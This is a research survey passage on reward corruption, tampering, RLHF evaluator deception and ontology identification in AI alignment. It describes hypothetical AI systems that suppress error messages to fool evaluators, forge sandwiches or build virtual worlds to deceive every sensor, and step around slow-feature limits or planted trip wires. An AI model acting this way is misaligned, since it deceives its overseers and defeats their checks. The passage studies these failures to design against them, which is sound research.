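An agent with no motive to steer what it learns to value may still have inadequate evidence to learn from, as the corrupted-reward results of 2017 showed. In the corrupted-reward model, each state *s* has a true reward *R*(*s*) between 0 and 1 and a corruption function *C*ₛ, and the agent observes *C*ₛ(*R*(*s*)). In an uncorrupted state, *C*ₛ leaves the reward unchanged. The same function can represent a hijacked wire, a software bug or a deceived observer, so the model covers the wax apricot case, which the narrow delusion box does not.

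A house robot might live in either of these two houses:

| Room | Observed reward in both houses | True reward in house A | True reward in house B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shower | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Kitchen | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Hall | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In house A, the shower short-circuits the reward sensor. In house B, the shower is truly good and the kitchen's reward is false. Each house has one corrupt room, and every observation the robot can make is the same in both, so it behaves the same way.

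The true rewards of each room add up to 1 across the two houses, so the robot's average rewards in A and B also add up to 1, whatever it does. Its regret in each house is how far its average reward falls short of the best room's reward, which is 0.8 in A and 1 in B. The two regrets therefore add up to 0.8, so at least one of them is 0.4 or more per step. The worst possible behaviour, living in the shower in A or the kitchen in B, has a regret of 0.8.

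The no-free-lunch theorem generalizes this argument. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, the worst-case regret of any agent is at least half that of the worst agent. To do better, designers must assume something about how observed and true rewards are related. Everitt and colleagues assume that some states are known to be safe and that at most *q* of the others are corrupt. The two houses satisfy this assumption with *q* = 1 and no safe rooms, so it isn't enough for ordinary rewards.

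### Reports about other rooms

With decoupled feedback, the robot could tell the two houses apart, because reports it receives in other rooms can contradict a corrupt room's report about itself. In house A, the reports received in the kitchen and the hall both give 0 for the shower. In house B, the reports received in the shower and the hall both give 0.2 for the kitchen. At most one of the three reports on each room is false, so the robot can trust the majority. Without a limit on corruption, however, it could not distinguish a world with no corruption from one where every state is corrupt but the reports all agree.

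The need for reports from elsewhere bears on a disagreement about direct learning. Some researchers argued that an agent that infers a person's goal from the person's actions is immune to corruption, because it has no incentive to corrupt its own evidence. Everitt and colleagues give a counterexample with two rooms. In room 2, the agent always perceives the person trying to stay, yet half the time they both end up in room 1. One explanation is that the person prefers room 2, but trying to stay there works only half the time. Another is that the person prefers room 1 and is trying to leave, which works half the time, but something in room 2 corrupts the agent's perception. Both hypotheses predict the same experience. If the agent considers corruption less likely, it stays in room 2 for good, possibly against the person's wishes.

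The problem arises because only room 2 provides evidence about which room the person prefers. Everitt and colleagues expect agents to do better if they learn values from stories, which are available in many places and can describe almost any state, or from careful human evaluations in a laboratory known to be safe. They also note that this agent may be less vulnerable than a reward maximiser, because it took a more contrived example to mislead it.

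When richer feedback is unavailable, an agent can limit the damage by optimising less hard. A quantilising agent chooses at random among all states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold. Suppose there are 1,000 rooms, at most one of them corrupt, with rewards spread fairly evenly up to 1. With a threshold of about 0.97, the agent chooses among at least 32 rooms, so it has at most a 1 in 32 chance of picking the corrupt one, and its average regret is at most about 0.06. Under the same conditions, an agent that always takes the highest observed reward can do almost as badly as possible. The protection depends on good rooms greatly outnumbering corrupt ones.

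### Evaluators who see only part of the state

Human evaluators can make consistent errors. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train language models, fits a reward function to people's comparisons of a system's behaviour. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when these people see only part of that behaviour. In its model, the evaluator forms beliefs about the hidden part and prefers whatever has the higher expected value under those beliefs. Ordinary RLHF then learns how good each outcome looks to the evaluator.

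In one example, an assistant installs software and can suppress error messages in the log that the evaluator reads. If the evaluator thinks a silent log is unlikely to hide a failure, suppressing errors scores better than showing them. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation: the policy makes the evaluator overestimate it more and gets a higher learned score. In the opposite fault, overjustification, the assistant gives up true value to keep the evaluator from underestimating it, for example by printing long logs that nobody wants. Lang and colleagues also analyze the case where each state always produces the same observation. They prove that a policy that is best by the learned score but not by the true one then shows at least one of these faults, compared with a truly optimal policy that the learned score does not rank best.

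One remedy is to interpret the feedback with a model of what the evaluator believed. This makes the likelihood more accurate, but several reward functions may still fit the feedback equally well. For example, a successful installation gives the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. Suppose the evaluator considers both cases equally likely and values such a log at 5. The feedback then fits a reward function that assigns 5 to each case, but it also fits one that assigns 0 to the installation without suppression and 10 to the one with it. More feedback of this kind cannot distinguish these reward functions, and an assistant that adopts the second will suppress errors.

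Lang and colleagues tested the remedy of accounting for the evaluator's beliefs in four small simulated settings where ordinary RLHF never found the best policy. The remedy found it in three and failed in the fourth because of the remaining ambiguity. The method was given the evaluator's exact beliefs in these simulations, but if the feedback leaves no ambiguity, small errors in the belief model cause only small errors in the inferred values.

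Nobody can list everything a real evaluator believes about a complex environment, so *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes beliefs using a limited set of features, such as whether a robot hand has grasped a ball. In an early experiment, evaluators watching a video approved of a hand that was only in front of the ball. If the designers know that the evaluators believed they saw a grasp, they can credit the approval to grasping. Ambiguity about what the evaluators value disappears if their beliefs vary enough across observations to separate every possible combination of features. If two features always vary together in their beliefs, the designers can learn only their combined value from the feedback. The designers need not know the true belief model exactly, provided their own model is flexible enough to represent everything compatible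 with it. Lang and Forré suggest adapting large pretrained models for this purpose but have not tested this.

The learner may also be unable to see the state. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies a learner that infers hidden states with an imperfect environment model, then fits a reward function to people's preferences over those inferred states. Collecting more preferences reduces the sampling error, but not the error from the model.

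The guarantee requires that mistakes about the state do not build up, which holds if α = (1 − κ)(4 − 3λ) is below 1. Here κ is the smallest overlap between the next-state predictions from any two states, and λ is the same measure for observations. With κ = 0.8 and λ = 0.5, α is 0.5, and the expected belief error stays below twice the bound on the error that the model adds at each step. But if the world contains something as ordinary as an apricot that stays on its plate until someone moves it, κ is 0 and α is at least 1. The theorem then gives no guarantee, although learning may still work, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

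### Missing rewards and occasional checks

A reward may also fail to reach the agent. In a monitored Markov decision process, the environment produces a reward at every step, but the agent sees it only through a monitor, which sometimes returns a blank. If the observer in the apricot room is away, the plate matters as much as before, so the agent should not treat the blank as a 0. A blank is easier to deal with than a false reward because the agent knows that something is missing. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) has the agent learn when rewards are visible so that it can plan which ones to observe. For rewards it can never observe, the standard is the best worst-case result the agent can guarantee. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls a process "hopeless" if none of its rewards are observable.

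*Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) considers agents that receive a free but possibly misleading signal and can pay to verify the true outcome. One theorem resembles the argument about the two houses. It concerns two worlds that give identical reports under every policy but have opposite outcomes, where the best policy in each world has value *v*. In at least one of the worlds, an agent that never verifies an outcome will fall short of *v* by at least *v* − 1/2 with probability at least one half.

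A few checks can be enough to escape this. Wang trained a language model on arithmetic with a reward model that it could exploit. Training on the reward model alone reduced accuracy from 0.82 to 0.32, while verifying 5% of the responses raised it to 0.98, as high as verifying all of them. The method starts from the predicted score and, for each verified response, adds the prediction error multiplied by 20, the inverse of 5%. If a wrong answer has a predicted score of 0.9, it gets 0.9 in 95% of cases and 0.9 − 18 = −17.1 in the other 5%. The average is 0, so the language model gains nothing on average by exploiting the reward model. The calculation needs a verifier that is correct, or wrong at a known rate, which excludes an observer who checks the plate and accepts wax apricots.

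## The environmental-goals problem in the research agendas of 2016

The designs described so far all need someone to supply a component that refers to the world instead of the signal. Hibbard's design needs a specification of John Smith, Everitt and Hutter's needs candidate utility functions that ignore the sensor, and a direct learner needs a likelihood that allows for faulty wires. In 2016, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, treated supplying such a component as a research problem in its own right. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) lists eight open topics, including "generalizable environmental goals", the problem of how to build systems that robustly pursue goals defined by the state of the environment instead of by sensory data.

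### Fooling every sensor at once

Suppose designers want a system to put food in a room. They might place various objects on a scale in front of a camera and have people label the readings from food as good and the rest as bad. Or a person in the room might press a reward button, as with the apricot. If the system can make an object that weighs as much as a sandwich and looks like one from where the camera and the person are, that object would produce the same readings and the same button press as a real sandwich. Providing food and making a fake would therefore be indistinguishable in the training data.

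Designers could add sensors that are harder to deceive, but Taylor and colleagues doubt that this will work for highly capable systems. They want the system to learn a goal that gives a low score to fooling all the sensors at once, even if the system could do it. This follows from their general standard that a solution is unsatisfactory in the long term if it depends on the system not knowing a fact it could discover or not thinking of a particular strategy. An apricot agent that behaves well only because it has never tried a wax apricot does not meet this standard.

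In a 2016 MIRI talk, *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, Taylor described the aim more simply as a system that keeps getting better at producing sandwiches as its capabilities grow, without reaching a "tipping point" where it has an incentive to do something else.

### Three things to specify

Taylor and colleagues credit Dewey and Hibbard with extending AIXI towards utility functions over world states. They say that such an agent needs three things from its designers:

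- **The type of the world state.** In the apricot room, this might be a list of objects and their positions.
- **A prior over utility functions.** This says how probable "apricot wanted" and "empty plate wanted" are before any evidence arrives.
- **A value-learning model.** This relates utility functions, changes of state and observations, for example by saying how likely the user is to press the button under each candidate function.

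Given a value-learning model, a representation of the world and a prior, the ideal agent is straightforward to define. It maximises expected utility while exploring enough to learn the utility function. Taylor and colleagues think value reinforcement learning eases only the problem of specifying the value-learning model, because it shows how an agent can sometimes use its reward as evidence. It does not settle how to represent the world or which prior would lead the agent to the goal its operators intended.

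That verdict seems right, and if anything generous, because Everitt and Hutter's value-learning model owes its simplicity to a judge who never errs.

### A goal state and a distance

Taylor and colleagues sketch one way to make progress. They assume that the system has already learned a world model in which a state *S* has a very large number of dimensions. Richens, Everitt and Abel have since supported this assumption in *General agents need world models* (2025), which proves that any agent able to generalise to multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. But a predictive model need not contain any simple variable that represents sandwiches.

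The designers therefore point to an example. A person puts a sandwich in the room while the system watches, and the designers record the state that the system believes the world is now in. This is the goal state, *G*. They also need a feature map φ, a function that compresses each state into a short list of numbers. The utility of a state is then

*U*(*S*) = −‖φ(*S*) − φ(*G*)‖²,

where the double bars stand for ordinary straight-line distance. Utility is 0 when the features of *S* match those of *G*, and falls with the square of the distance between them.

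Whether this works depends on φ, and Taylor and colleagues test it on three states:

- **State A.** The system has put a real sandwich in the room.
- **State B.** The system has put a printed picture of a sandwich in front of the camera and a rock of the right weight on the scale, and has tricked the person into pressing the button.
- **State C.** The system has unplugged the camera and the scale and connected itself to a virtual world of its own making. Whatever it does from now on, its observations will be those that would have followed from state A.

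States A and B give the same observations at present, so φ has to draw on something else. Taylor and colleagues suggest choosing φ so that a simple function of φ(*S*) predicts future observations well. If the system moves the camera in state B, it will see that the sandwich is printed on paper, while in state A it will still see a sandwich. (Their text swaps the two labels at this point.)

Suppose φ consists of two features, the probability of seeing a sandwich if the camera stays where it is and the probability of seeing one if the camera moves.

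| State | Sandwich seen if the camera stays | Sandwich seen if the camera moves | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| G, the recorded example | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A, a real sandwich | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B, picture and rock | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| C, virtual world | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Prediction separates the real sandwich from the picture because some action would expose the picture. No action would expose the virtual world, so state C gets full utility. The system's full state may well include the fact that the camera is unplugged, since the system remembers unplugging it. But φ keeps only what helps to predict observations, and this fact no longer helps once the virtual world is permanent. A model trained only on prediction can lose track of a permanently hidden plate for the same reason.

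Taylor and colleagues see no clear reason for a system to build a virtual world instead of making a sandwich, because the sandwich is probably easier to make. They expect the incentive to build a virtual world to be stronger when the task is very difficult.

The distance also causes trouble when nobody forges anything, because it treats every feature of the recorded example as part of the goal. The person who brought the sandwich was in the room when the designers recorded *G*, and a person's presence helps to predict camera frames. If φ has a third feature for this, a real sandwich gets a utility of −1 once the person has left, the same as the picture and the rock with the person still there, so the system has a reason to keep the person from leaving. The designers could solve this by recording further examples without the person, but they would have to think of every such feature.

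### Slow features and the triangle inequality

To separate the real sandwich from the virtual world, Taylor and colleagues look at how the system got there. Call the state one step before the virtual world C′. In C′ the system can still back out and see that there is no sandwich, so C′ and A predict different observations for some actions, and φ(C′) is plausibly far from φ(A). By the triangle inequality, going from one point to another through a third is never shorter than going directly:

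‖φ(C′) − φ(A)‖ ≤ ‖φ(C′) − φ(C)‖ + ‖φ(C) − φ(A)‖.

If φ(C′) is at distance 1 from φ(A) and φ(C) is at distance 0.1 from φ(A), the features must have jumped by at least 0.9 in the single step from C′ to C. Taylor and colleagues propose to allow only "slow" features, which cannot make such jumps. If features can change by at most 0.2 per step, φ(C) must be at least 0.8 from φ(A), and the utility of entering the virtual world is at most −0.64.

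The inequality holds, but limiting each step does not limit their sum. The system could program its virtual world to release it on request, with a probability that falls in stages from 1 to 0. Suppose the only feature is the chance that the system would still see a sandwich if it tried to check the room. This chance is 0 while release is certain and 1 once release is impossible.

| Steps after C′ | Chance of release | Feature | Utility |
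|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.64 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.36 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.16 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.04 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

No step breaks the limit, and after five steps the system has full utility in an empty room. Over a hundred steps, this plan has a total loss of 2.2, compared with 100 for leaving the room empty and the camera connected. With a limit of 0.01 per step, reaching full utility would take a hundred steps and the loss would rise to about 34, but a system that plans far enough ahead would still choose this plan.

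The limit also applies when a real sandwich appears. If the person put down the sandwich in a single step just before the designers recorded *G*, the features of the room without a sandwich can be at most 0.2 away from φ(*G*). That room then has a utility of at least −0.04, so the system has almost no reason to make a sandwich. The designers could wait for the features to catch up before recording *G*, but then a real sandwich would also give full utility only after a delay, and the system can wait just as easily inside its virtual world.

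Existing methods also do not provide a strict limit. Slow-feature methods usually keep the average change over the training data small, and one large jump in ten thousand steps hardly affects that average.

Slowness could still help if real progress were gradual and every route into a delusion were abrupt, but a system that gains from a gradual route into a delusion will look for one. Taylor and colleagues say only that the proposal is worth exploring, and that it needs to be formalised further and studied in theory and experiment.

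### A toy problem with a widening range of actions

Arbital's article on environmental goals restates the apricot room as a problem that somebody could program, though it notes that nobody had yet tested it. Hidden variables *E*₁ to *E*ₙ describe the environment, and *E*₁ is 1 if there is an apricot on the plate. The agent receives a simple reward *R* and a camera frame that depends on these variables in a complicated way. Its actions affect the variables' next values.

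During training, the designers restrict the agent's actions. For example, if an action is a list of numbers, they might limit each number to between 0 and 0.5. Under this restriction, the agent can change only the variables *E*₁ to *E*ₘ. The other variables stay at 0, and while they do, the reward equals *E*₁. After training, the designers remove the restriction. The agent can then change the other variables too, and some of their values produce reward without an apricot, more reliably than apricots do.

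We can picture the numbers as the reach of the agent's arm. Up to 0.5, the arm reaches the plate and a fruit bowl. Beyond that, it also reaches the reward cable and a shelf with more fruit. Suppose placing an apricot succeeds 90% of the time and pulling the cable always brings reward. An agent that has learned to pursue *R* will switch from apricots to the cable as soon as it can. An agent that has learned to pursue *E*₁ will leave the cable alone and reach for fruit on the shelf when the bowl is empty. The designers cannot tell from the clamped phase which kind of agent they have, because *R* and *E*₁ were equal throughout that phase.

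To solve the problem as Arbital states it, a method must produce agents that use their new range of action to pursue *E*₁ more effectively. This rules out simply switching off the agent's learning before the clamp comes off, because that would also stop the agent from finding better ways to fetch apricots.

The toy problem must not contain a tamper-proof sensor either. If one part of the camera frame always matched *E*₁, an agent could learn to maximise that part and appear to have solved the problem. A real agent could put a television screen in front of the camera, and that part would no longer match *E*₁. At some point in training, the agent must therefore be able to interfere with every channel it receives. If the designers add a second signal, *Q*, that reports interference with *R*, the agent must eventually be able to interfere with *Q* too.

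### Identifying causes or learning not to tamper

Arbital outlines two approaches. One is to identify the right cause. The designers assume that the environment is structured as a Bayesian network, like the models in Hibbard's examples. They look for an algorithm that can single out *E*₁ while the agent is passive and so cannot have interfered with the signals. The agent must then keep pursuing *E*₁ once it can take a wider range of actions.

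The other approach is to train the agent not to tamper. The designers repeatedly expand the agent's range of actions, and each expansion gives it a new and easier way to get a false reward. In the early rounds, *Q* identifies which rewards were false. The designers then switch *Q* off and test whether the agent has learned to avoid false rewards in general.

In the article, Yudkowsky says that avoiding tampering is probably much closer to what researchers could try with the software of the time, but he prefers identifying causes because an agent trained not to tamper may learn only to avoid interference that it causes itself. If somebody else interfered with the reward button, an agent that pursues apricots should keep putting apricots on plates, but an agent that has learned only to avoid its own tampering has no rule for that case. Yudkowsky still thinks avoidance is worth trying because,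 in the best case, an agent would solve the training problem by learning to identify causes.

This comparison assumes that the first approach has succeeded, and a companion article, Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, explains why that is hard. One person puts objects on a pedestal in front of a webcam, and another presses a button on seeing a strawberry. The label comes at the end of a chain of causes:

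strawberry on the pedestal → the person sees it → the person judges it to be a strawberry → the person presses the button

A concept from later in the chain predicts the labels at least as well as one from earlier. Suppose the labeller slips and presses the button while a scarf is on the pedestal. No fact about strawberries predicts that label, but "whatever makes somebody press the button" does. If a thousand labels include three such mistakes, "strawberry" predicts 997 correctly and "button press" predicts all of them. Keeping the agent passive prevents it from causing errors, but the labeller's own errors still make the wrong concept fit the labels better.

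Experiments with real objects make the problem worse. An agent can test whether plastic strawberries count as strawberries by making one and seeing whether the labeller presses the button. If the plastic strawberry fools the labeller, the agent will treat the button press as evidence that they do. Arbital suggests that the agent should instead describe imaginary cases in enough detail for people to judge them.

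Another suggestion is to forbid any concept that depends on the agent's model of the labeller. But a very detailed description of an object's surface could amount to a description of what fools the labeller, and would fit the labels better than the plain concept. The article still describes the problem as approachable, for instance by capping the complexity of the concept once the agent has learned it well enough.

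Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* proposes a test for any such algorithm. The algorithm must have a causal model, be able to learn concepts at any level of that model, including raw sense data, and be able to pursue a learned concept as a goal. It must also have the option of deceiving its own senses or making fake objects. It passes if it still pursues only the version of the goal that concerns the cause of its sense data. If it could not have learned the sensory goal, or could not have cheated, its good behavior would not be evidence that it had solved the problem.

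### Reward hacking in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), another agenda from that year, approaches the problem from practical machine learning. It discusses reward hacking, where an agent gets a high reward in a formally valid way that its designers did not intend. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for not seeing any messes can earn that reward by closing its eyes.

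The paper lists six sources of the problem. Two of them amount to the environmental-goals problem: tasks are usually about the outside world, which the agent only partly observes, and the machinery that computes the reward is something the agent could alter. The other four are bugs in complicated systems, learned concepts that can fail on unusual inputs, feedback loops, and proxies that stop tracking the task when an agent optimises them hard. As an example of a proxy, a cleaning robot's success may normally correlate with how much bleach it uses, but if it is rewarded for using bleach, it can earn reward by pouring bleach down the drain.

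Taylor and colleagues write that the whole reward-hacking problem can be seen as stemming from a failure to specify suitable environmental goals. The robot with the bleach shows why the word "suitable" matters. Its goal is wrong even though it is an environmental goal, since the amount of bleach used is a fact about the environment and the robot deceives no sensor when it empties the bottle.

Everitt and colleagues did not count such failures as reward tampering, and other later work makes a similar distinction. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats wireheading as the part of reward hacking that interferes with measurement. It argues that wireheading requires architectures that prevent agents from gaining control of their reward signals, whereas the reward hacking seen so far requires better-specified rewards. Defining utility over states removes an agent's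 motive to close its eyes, but it does not fix a badly specified objective, as in the bleach example.

Two of the remedies in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* resemble state-based utility. "Model lookahead" bases reward on the future states the agent anticipates, so the agent evaluates any plan to replace its reward function using the current one, as in current-reward-function optimisation. "Variable indifference" has the agent optimise some variables in its environment without trying to influence others, such as the reward function or people's behaviour. The paper adds that the chosen variables must be the ones the designers care about, not partially observed versions of them, which again raises the problem of specifying a goal about the object itself instead of the agent's image of it.

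Some of the other remedies would fail the standard that Taylor and colleagues set. "Adversarial blinding" trains the agent so that it cannot understand how its reward is produced, which works only while the agent remains ignorant of something it might otherwise discover. "Trip wires" are weaknesses that designers plant and monitor, but "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" concedes that a sufficiently capable agent might recognize them and cheat less visibly. Combining several reward functions makes cheating harder but does not help when they all fail together, as the camera, the scale and the person do in state B. A cap on reward does not stop the robot from closing its eyes, because doing so earns it only the ordinary reward for a clean office.

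The difference comes from the groups' aims. Amodei and colleagues thought a full solution would be very difficult, and they wanted partial measures that researchers could test on existing systems and combine. They also proposed an experiment with a more realistic version of Ring and Orseau's delusion box, a physics simulation rich enough that an agent might be able to distort what it sees by bending the light around itself. Researchers could look for learning methods that achieve goals in the outside world across many such environments. Arbital's toy problem is stricter, because the new ways to cheat appear only after the agent has learned its goal.

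### Stable pointers to value

MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced Abram Demski as one of four new full-time researchers. Demski returned to the problem in *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018), a forum post that compares three ways of teaching a system to build bridges.

The simplest approach is to train a classifier to recognise a successfully built bridge from the system's observations. The system can then fool the classifier by playing a video of bridge-building in front of its own camera. The designers can add examples of videos playing on a television set and label them as failures, but they cannot foresee every trick, especially if the system keeps learning while the classifier stays the same.

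In what Demski calls model-utility learning, the system first learns a model of the world only by predicting its observations. The classifier takes the model's state as input instead of the observations. This resembles Hibbard's design but uses labelled examples instead of a written specification. If the system finds a new way to fool itself, the classifier may now reject the plan for the right reason, which is that it does not involve a physical bridge. If the model later changes, the designers can retrain the classifier on the original examples.

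Demski identifies a flaw that more examples cannot fix. People labelled the training examples, so the hypothesis that "building a bridge" means "a situation that people recorded and labelled as building a bridge for this system" fits every example at least as well as the intended meaning. To refute it, the designers would need an example that they had both labelled and not labelled as a bridge. By contrast, a single labelled example can rule out the television trick.

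The third approach, human hypothesis evaluation, lets people judge the system's hypotheses as well as its examples. For instance, they might classify bridges in imaginary worlds where nobody is labelling anything. A positive answer would be evidence against the hypothesis about recorded situations, but not against "whatever people approve of when they read a description", because this concept lies further along the same chain of causes and every answer people give fits it. Demski adds that the designers would also need a way to explain the system's learned model in terms people can understand, which is a large problem in itself.

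The post compares these approaches with three kinds of agent. Observation-utility agents avoid the reward maximiser's incentive to hack its reward, but if they are learning what a person wants, they may still manipulate that person. Approval-directed agents choose each action by whether a person would approve of it, but they rely on a learned model of that person's judgement and may plan less well. In both comparisons, changing how feedback reaches the system removes a whole class of failures that designers would otherwise have to patch one by one, but introduces a new class.

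### What became of the agenda

When MIRI announced the agenda in 2016, in *New paper*, it planned to spend about half its research time on the eight topics. For environmental goals, it intended to focus on building world models in which designers can specify a goal about the environment, a problem it called ontology identification.

Little came of the plan. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (April 2017) files most of the agenda's research under "error tolerance" and "value specification". It rates progress in 2016 at 1 for error tolerance and 2 for value specification, on a scale from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable), and predicts 1 for each in 2017. It also says MIRI would put more effort into new, exploratory research that it would not publish, at least through late 2017. By July, Taylor and LaVictoire had left MIRI. In December, the *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017) placed most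 of the agenda under "robust delegation", the problem of handing a task to another agent that one can trust to carry it out.

Taylor, who had officially led the project, attributed the lack of progress mainly to the difficulty of the problems in a personal statement, *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda* (2017). The group had chosen the problems because they seemed important and plausibly solvable, but had no strong intuition that anyone could solve them. The case for optimism about environmental goals was that reward signals are a flawed method and that humans seem to do something different. Taylor also doubted whether this problem has a recognisable mathematical statement, and found it hard to imagine the premises or conclusions of a proof.

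The work on tampering produced theorems and the agenda did not, partly because Everitt and Hutter began with a state already divided into the sensor and everything else. This division let them prove that an agent has no incentive to alter its sensor. The environmental-goals problem is how a learning system could come to have such a division, and proving anything about that would have required a definition of success, which nobody had.

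The slow progress is only weak evidence that the problem cannot be solved, because few people worked on it and Taylor reports mostly doing other things while officially in charge. Taylor still recommended the paper as a list of problems to think about.

Demski collected the *Stable Pointers* posts in a 2019 sequence and called them "brainstorming" posts. *Learning Normativity*, a research agenda from 2020, builds on several of them but moves away from utility functions. It argues that norms result from complex negotiation between people, so a system can learn them without assuming that anybody is maximising a fixed set of values.

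Researchers still study the original question, mostly under other names. *Half-baked idea*, a later forum post that proposes a method for learning environmental goals, still calls the problem "super important" and lists it beside ontology identification, the pointers problem and eliciting latent knowledge. Researchers working on those problems usually start from a model that the system has already learned, and ask how to find the part of it that represents what the goal refers to, such as a sandwich.

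## Finding the goal inside a model the agent has learned

A utility function over states scores the states in the agent's model. If the agent learns that model itself, the variables that describe the states are whichever ones helped it predict, and they can change when it learns something new. Hibbard assumed that an algorithm would match the designer's specification to the right part of the model. Other researchers have studied what such an algorithm would have to do, and whether the model always contains a part that matches the specification.

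### A corridor with one square too few

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent that replaces the model in which its designers defined its goal. An ontology is the set of things and states that a model contains. De Blanc calls the replacement an ontological crisis, because the agent must translate its utility function before it can plan again. The crisis is mild if retraining swaps two numbers in a belief state, since both numbers still exist afterwards. It is harder to resolve if the old states have no exact counterparts in the new model. AIXI avoids such crises because its goal refers only to percepts, and the set of possible percept sequences never changes.

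Suppose the agent has a utility function *U*₀ over the states of its old model and now believes a new model. De Blanc's method looks for a map φ that turns each new state *s*′ into a probability distribution over old states *s*. The new utility function is then

*U*₁(*s*′) = Σ φ(*s* | *s*′) · *U*₀(*s*), summed over all old states *s*.

To choose φ, the method also uses a second map, from old states to new ones. The two maps should let each model simulate the other. For example, if we translate a new state into the old model, take an action there and translate the result back, we should get roughly what the new model predicts. A translated state should also give the same sensor readings as the original. A program adjusts both maps to make the total mismatch small.

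In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The best φ from ten runs of the program is almost certain about every new square except the middle one:

| New square | Old square, according to φ | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was the old third square |
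|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent still goes to the right end, as de Blanc thinks it should. The last column applies the same map to a goal that the paper does not discuss. The old third square was one step from the right end and two steps from the left end. In the longer corridor, the fourth square is one step from the right end, and the third is two steps from the left end. The old utility function doesn't specify which description the designers had in mind, so the values 1 and 0.496 reflect only how the program matched the squares.

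The simulation is also imperfect. An agent that steps right from new square 2 reaches square 3, but the maps give square 3 a probability of only 0.283 and square 4 a probability of 0.715. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models, and presents it as a starting point.

### Diamonds in a universe without fundamental atoms

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) made the general problem part of MIRI's research agenda under the name ontology identification. The problem is to find a goal's terms in a world model that may use a different ontology from the one in which the goal is stated. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) illustrates it with the seemingly easy-to-define goal of making as much diamond as possible. The agent's score is the number of carbon atoms covalently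 bonded to four other carbon atoms, added up over time. A program among AIXI's hypotheses may represent atoms somewhere, but there is no general rule for locating that representation.

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* sets this difficulty aside to show another. It describes a version of AIXI whose every hypothesis is a universe of classical atoms, written in a fixed format, so that a simple function can count the diamond in each. The agent then runs in our universe, where atoms have nuclei and obey quantum mechanics. None of its hypotheses describes this directly. The simplest one that fits its experiments will be a universe of classical atoms containing an enormous computer that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the agent's webcam. The agent will then try to make diamond in the imaginary universe outside that computer.

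Allowing quantum hypotheses would not help if the utility function gave them all the same value. Suppose the agent assigns probability 0.999999 to a quantum universe, where its utility is always 0, and 0.000001 to the atomic universe with the computer. It would prefer a plan that makes one gram of diamond in the atomic universe, worth a millionth of a gram in expectation, to a plan that makes a thousand tonnes of real diamond, which is worth nothing to it.

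A sensible agent would decide that a carbon atom had been a nucleus with six protons all along, and count those nuclei. Arbital calls this utility rebinding and reports no known formula for it. Rebinding can also require value judgements. An agent that has just learned about neutrons has to decide whether carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon, counts towards diamond. Its designers could let it ask them, but "designer" is also a term in the old ontology and may itself need rebinding.

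According to Arbital, the problem is likely to appear well before an agent discovers new physics. A practical agent would model an aeroplane as wings and engines and use atoms only for chemistry, and it could change its representation of diamond just because another one took less computation. One suggestion is to restrict hypotheses to a causal language that designers can read, such as the dynamic Bayesian networks in Hibbard's examples. A program could then search the model for things bonded to four others of the same kind in a tetrahedral arrangement, and the designers could run it again after every update.

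A commenter on the page objects that the difficulty comes from writing the goal by hand. If an agent first learned what "programmer" means from its perceptions, it could use the same mechanism to relearn the word under a new physical theory. This seems right, since nobody expects to define human goals as atom counts, but the learning mechanism then has to extract the intended concept from what people say and do.

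### Values that refer to a person's own model

People have learned models too, and their goals refer to variables in those models. *The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) represents a person as an ideal Bayesian agent that has a causal model of the world and maximises expected utility. Most variables in the model are latent, meaning the person infers them and never observes them directly. Examples are trees, cars and other people's happiness. The pointers problem is to determine which variables, if any, in the world or in another agent's model correspond to these latent variables.

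The person wants the variables to actually have good values, not just to estimate that they do. Yet the variables may exist only in the person's model. Wentworth's example is someone who wants ghosts to be happy. An AI that adopts this person's model can represent the goal but will predict the world badly, while an AI with a better model has no variable for the happiness of ghosts. The same problem affects more ordinary goals whenever the person's model is wrong.

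Behaviour gives limited evidence about such values. An AI that learned only from someone's choices could not tell whether they care about the happiness of people those choices will never affect, because they would choose the same way if they didn't care. Asking people to compare possible worlds doesn't settle the matter either. In another of Wentworth's examples, an AI shows people pictures from different worlds, and they rank a world low if they notice mass graves, but not if the pictures don't show the genocide. The AI may conclude that people want genocides to stay out of the news.

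This failure resembles wireheading, but Wentworth points out that calling it an error assumes a solution to the pointers problem. We can say that people's estimates differ from the truth only if their variables refer to something true or false in the world. The variable for "tree" probably does, because trees form a repeating pattern, and an agent with a very different model could also find that examining one tree helps to predict others.

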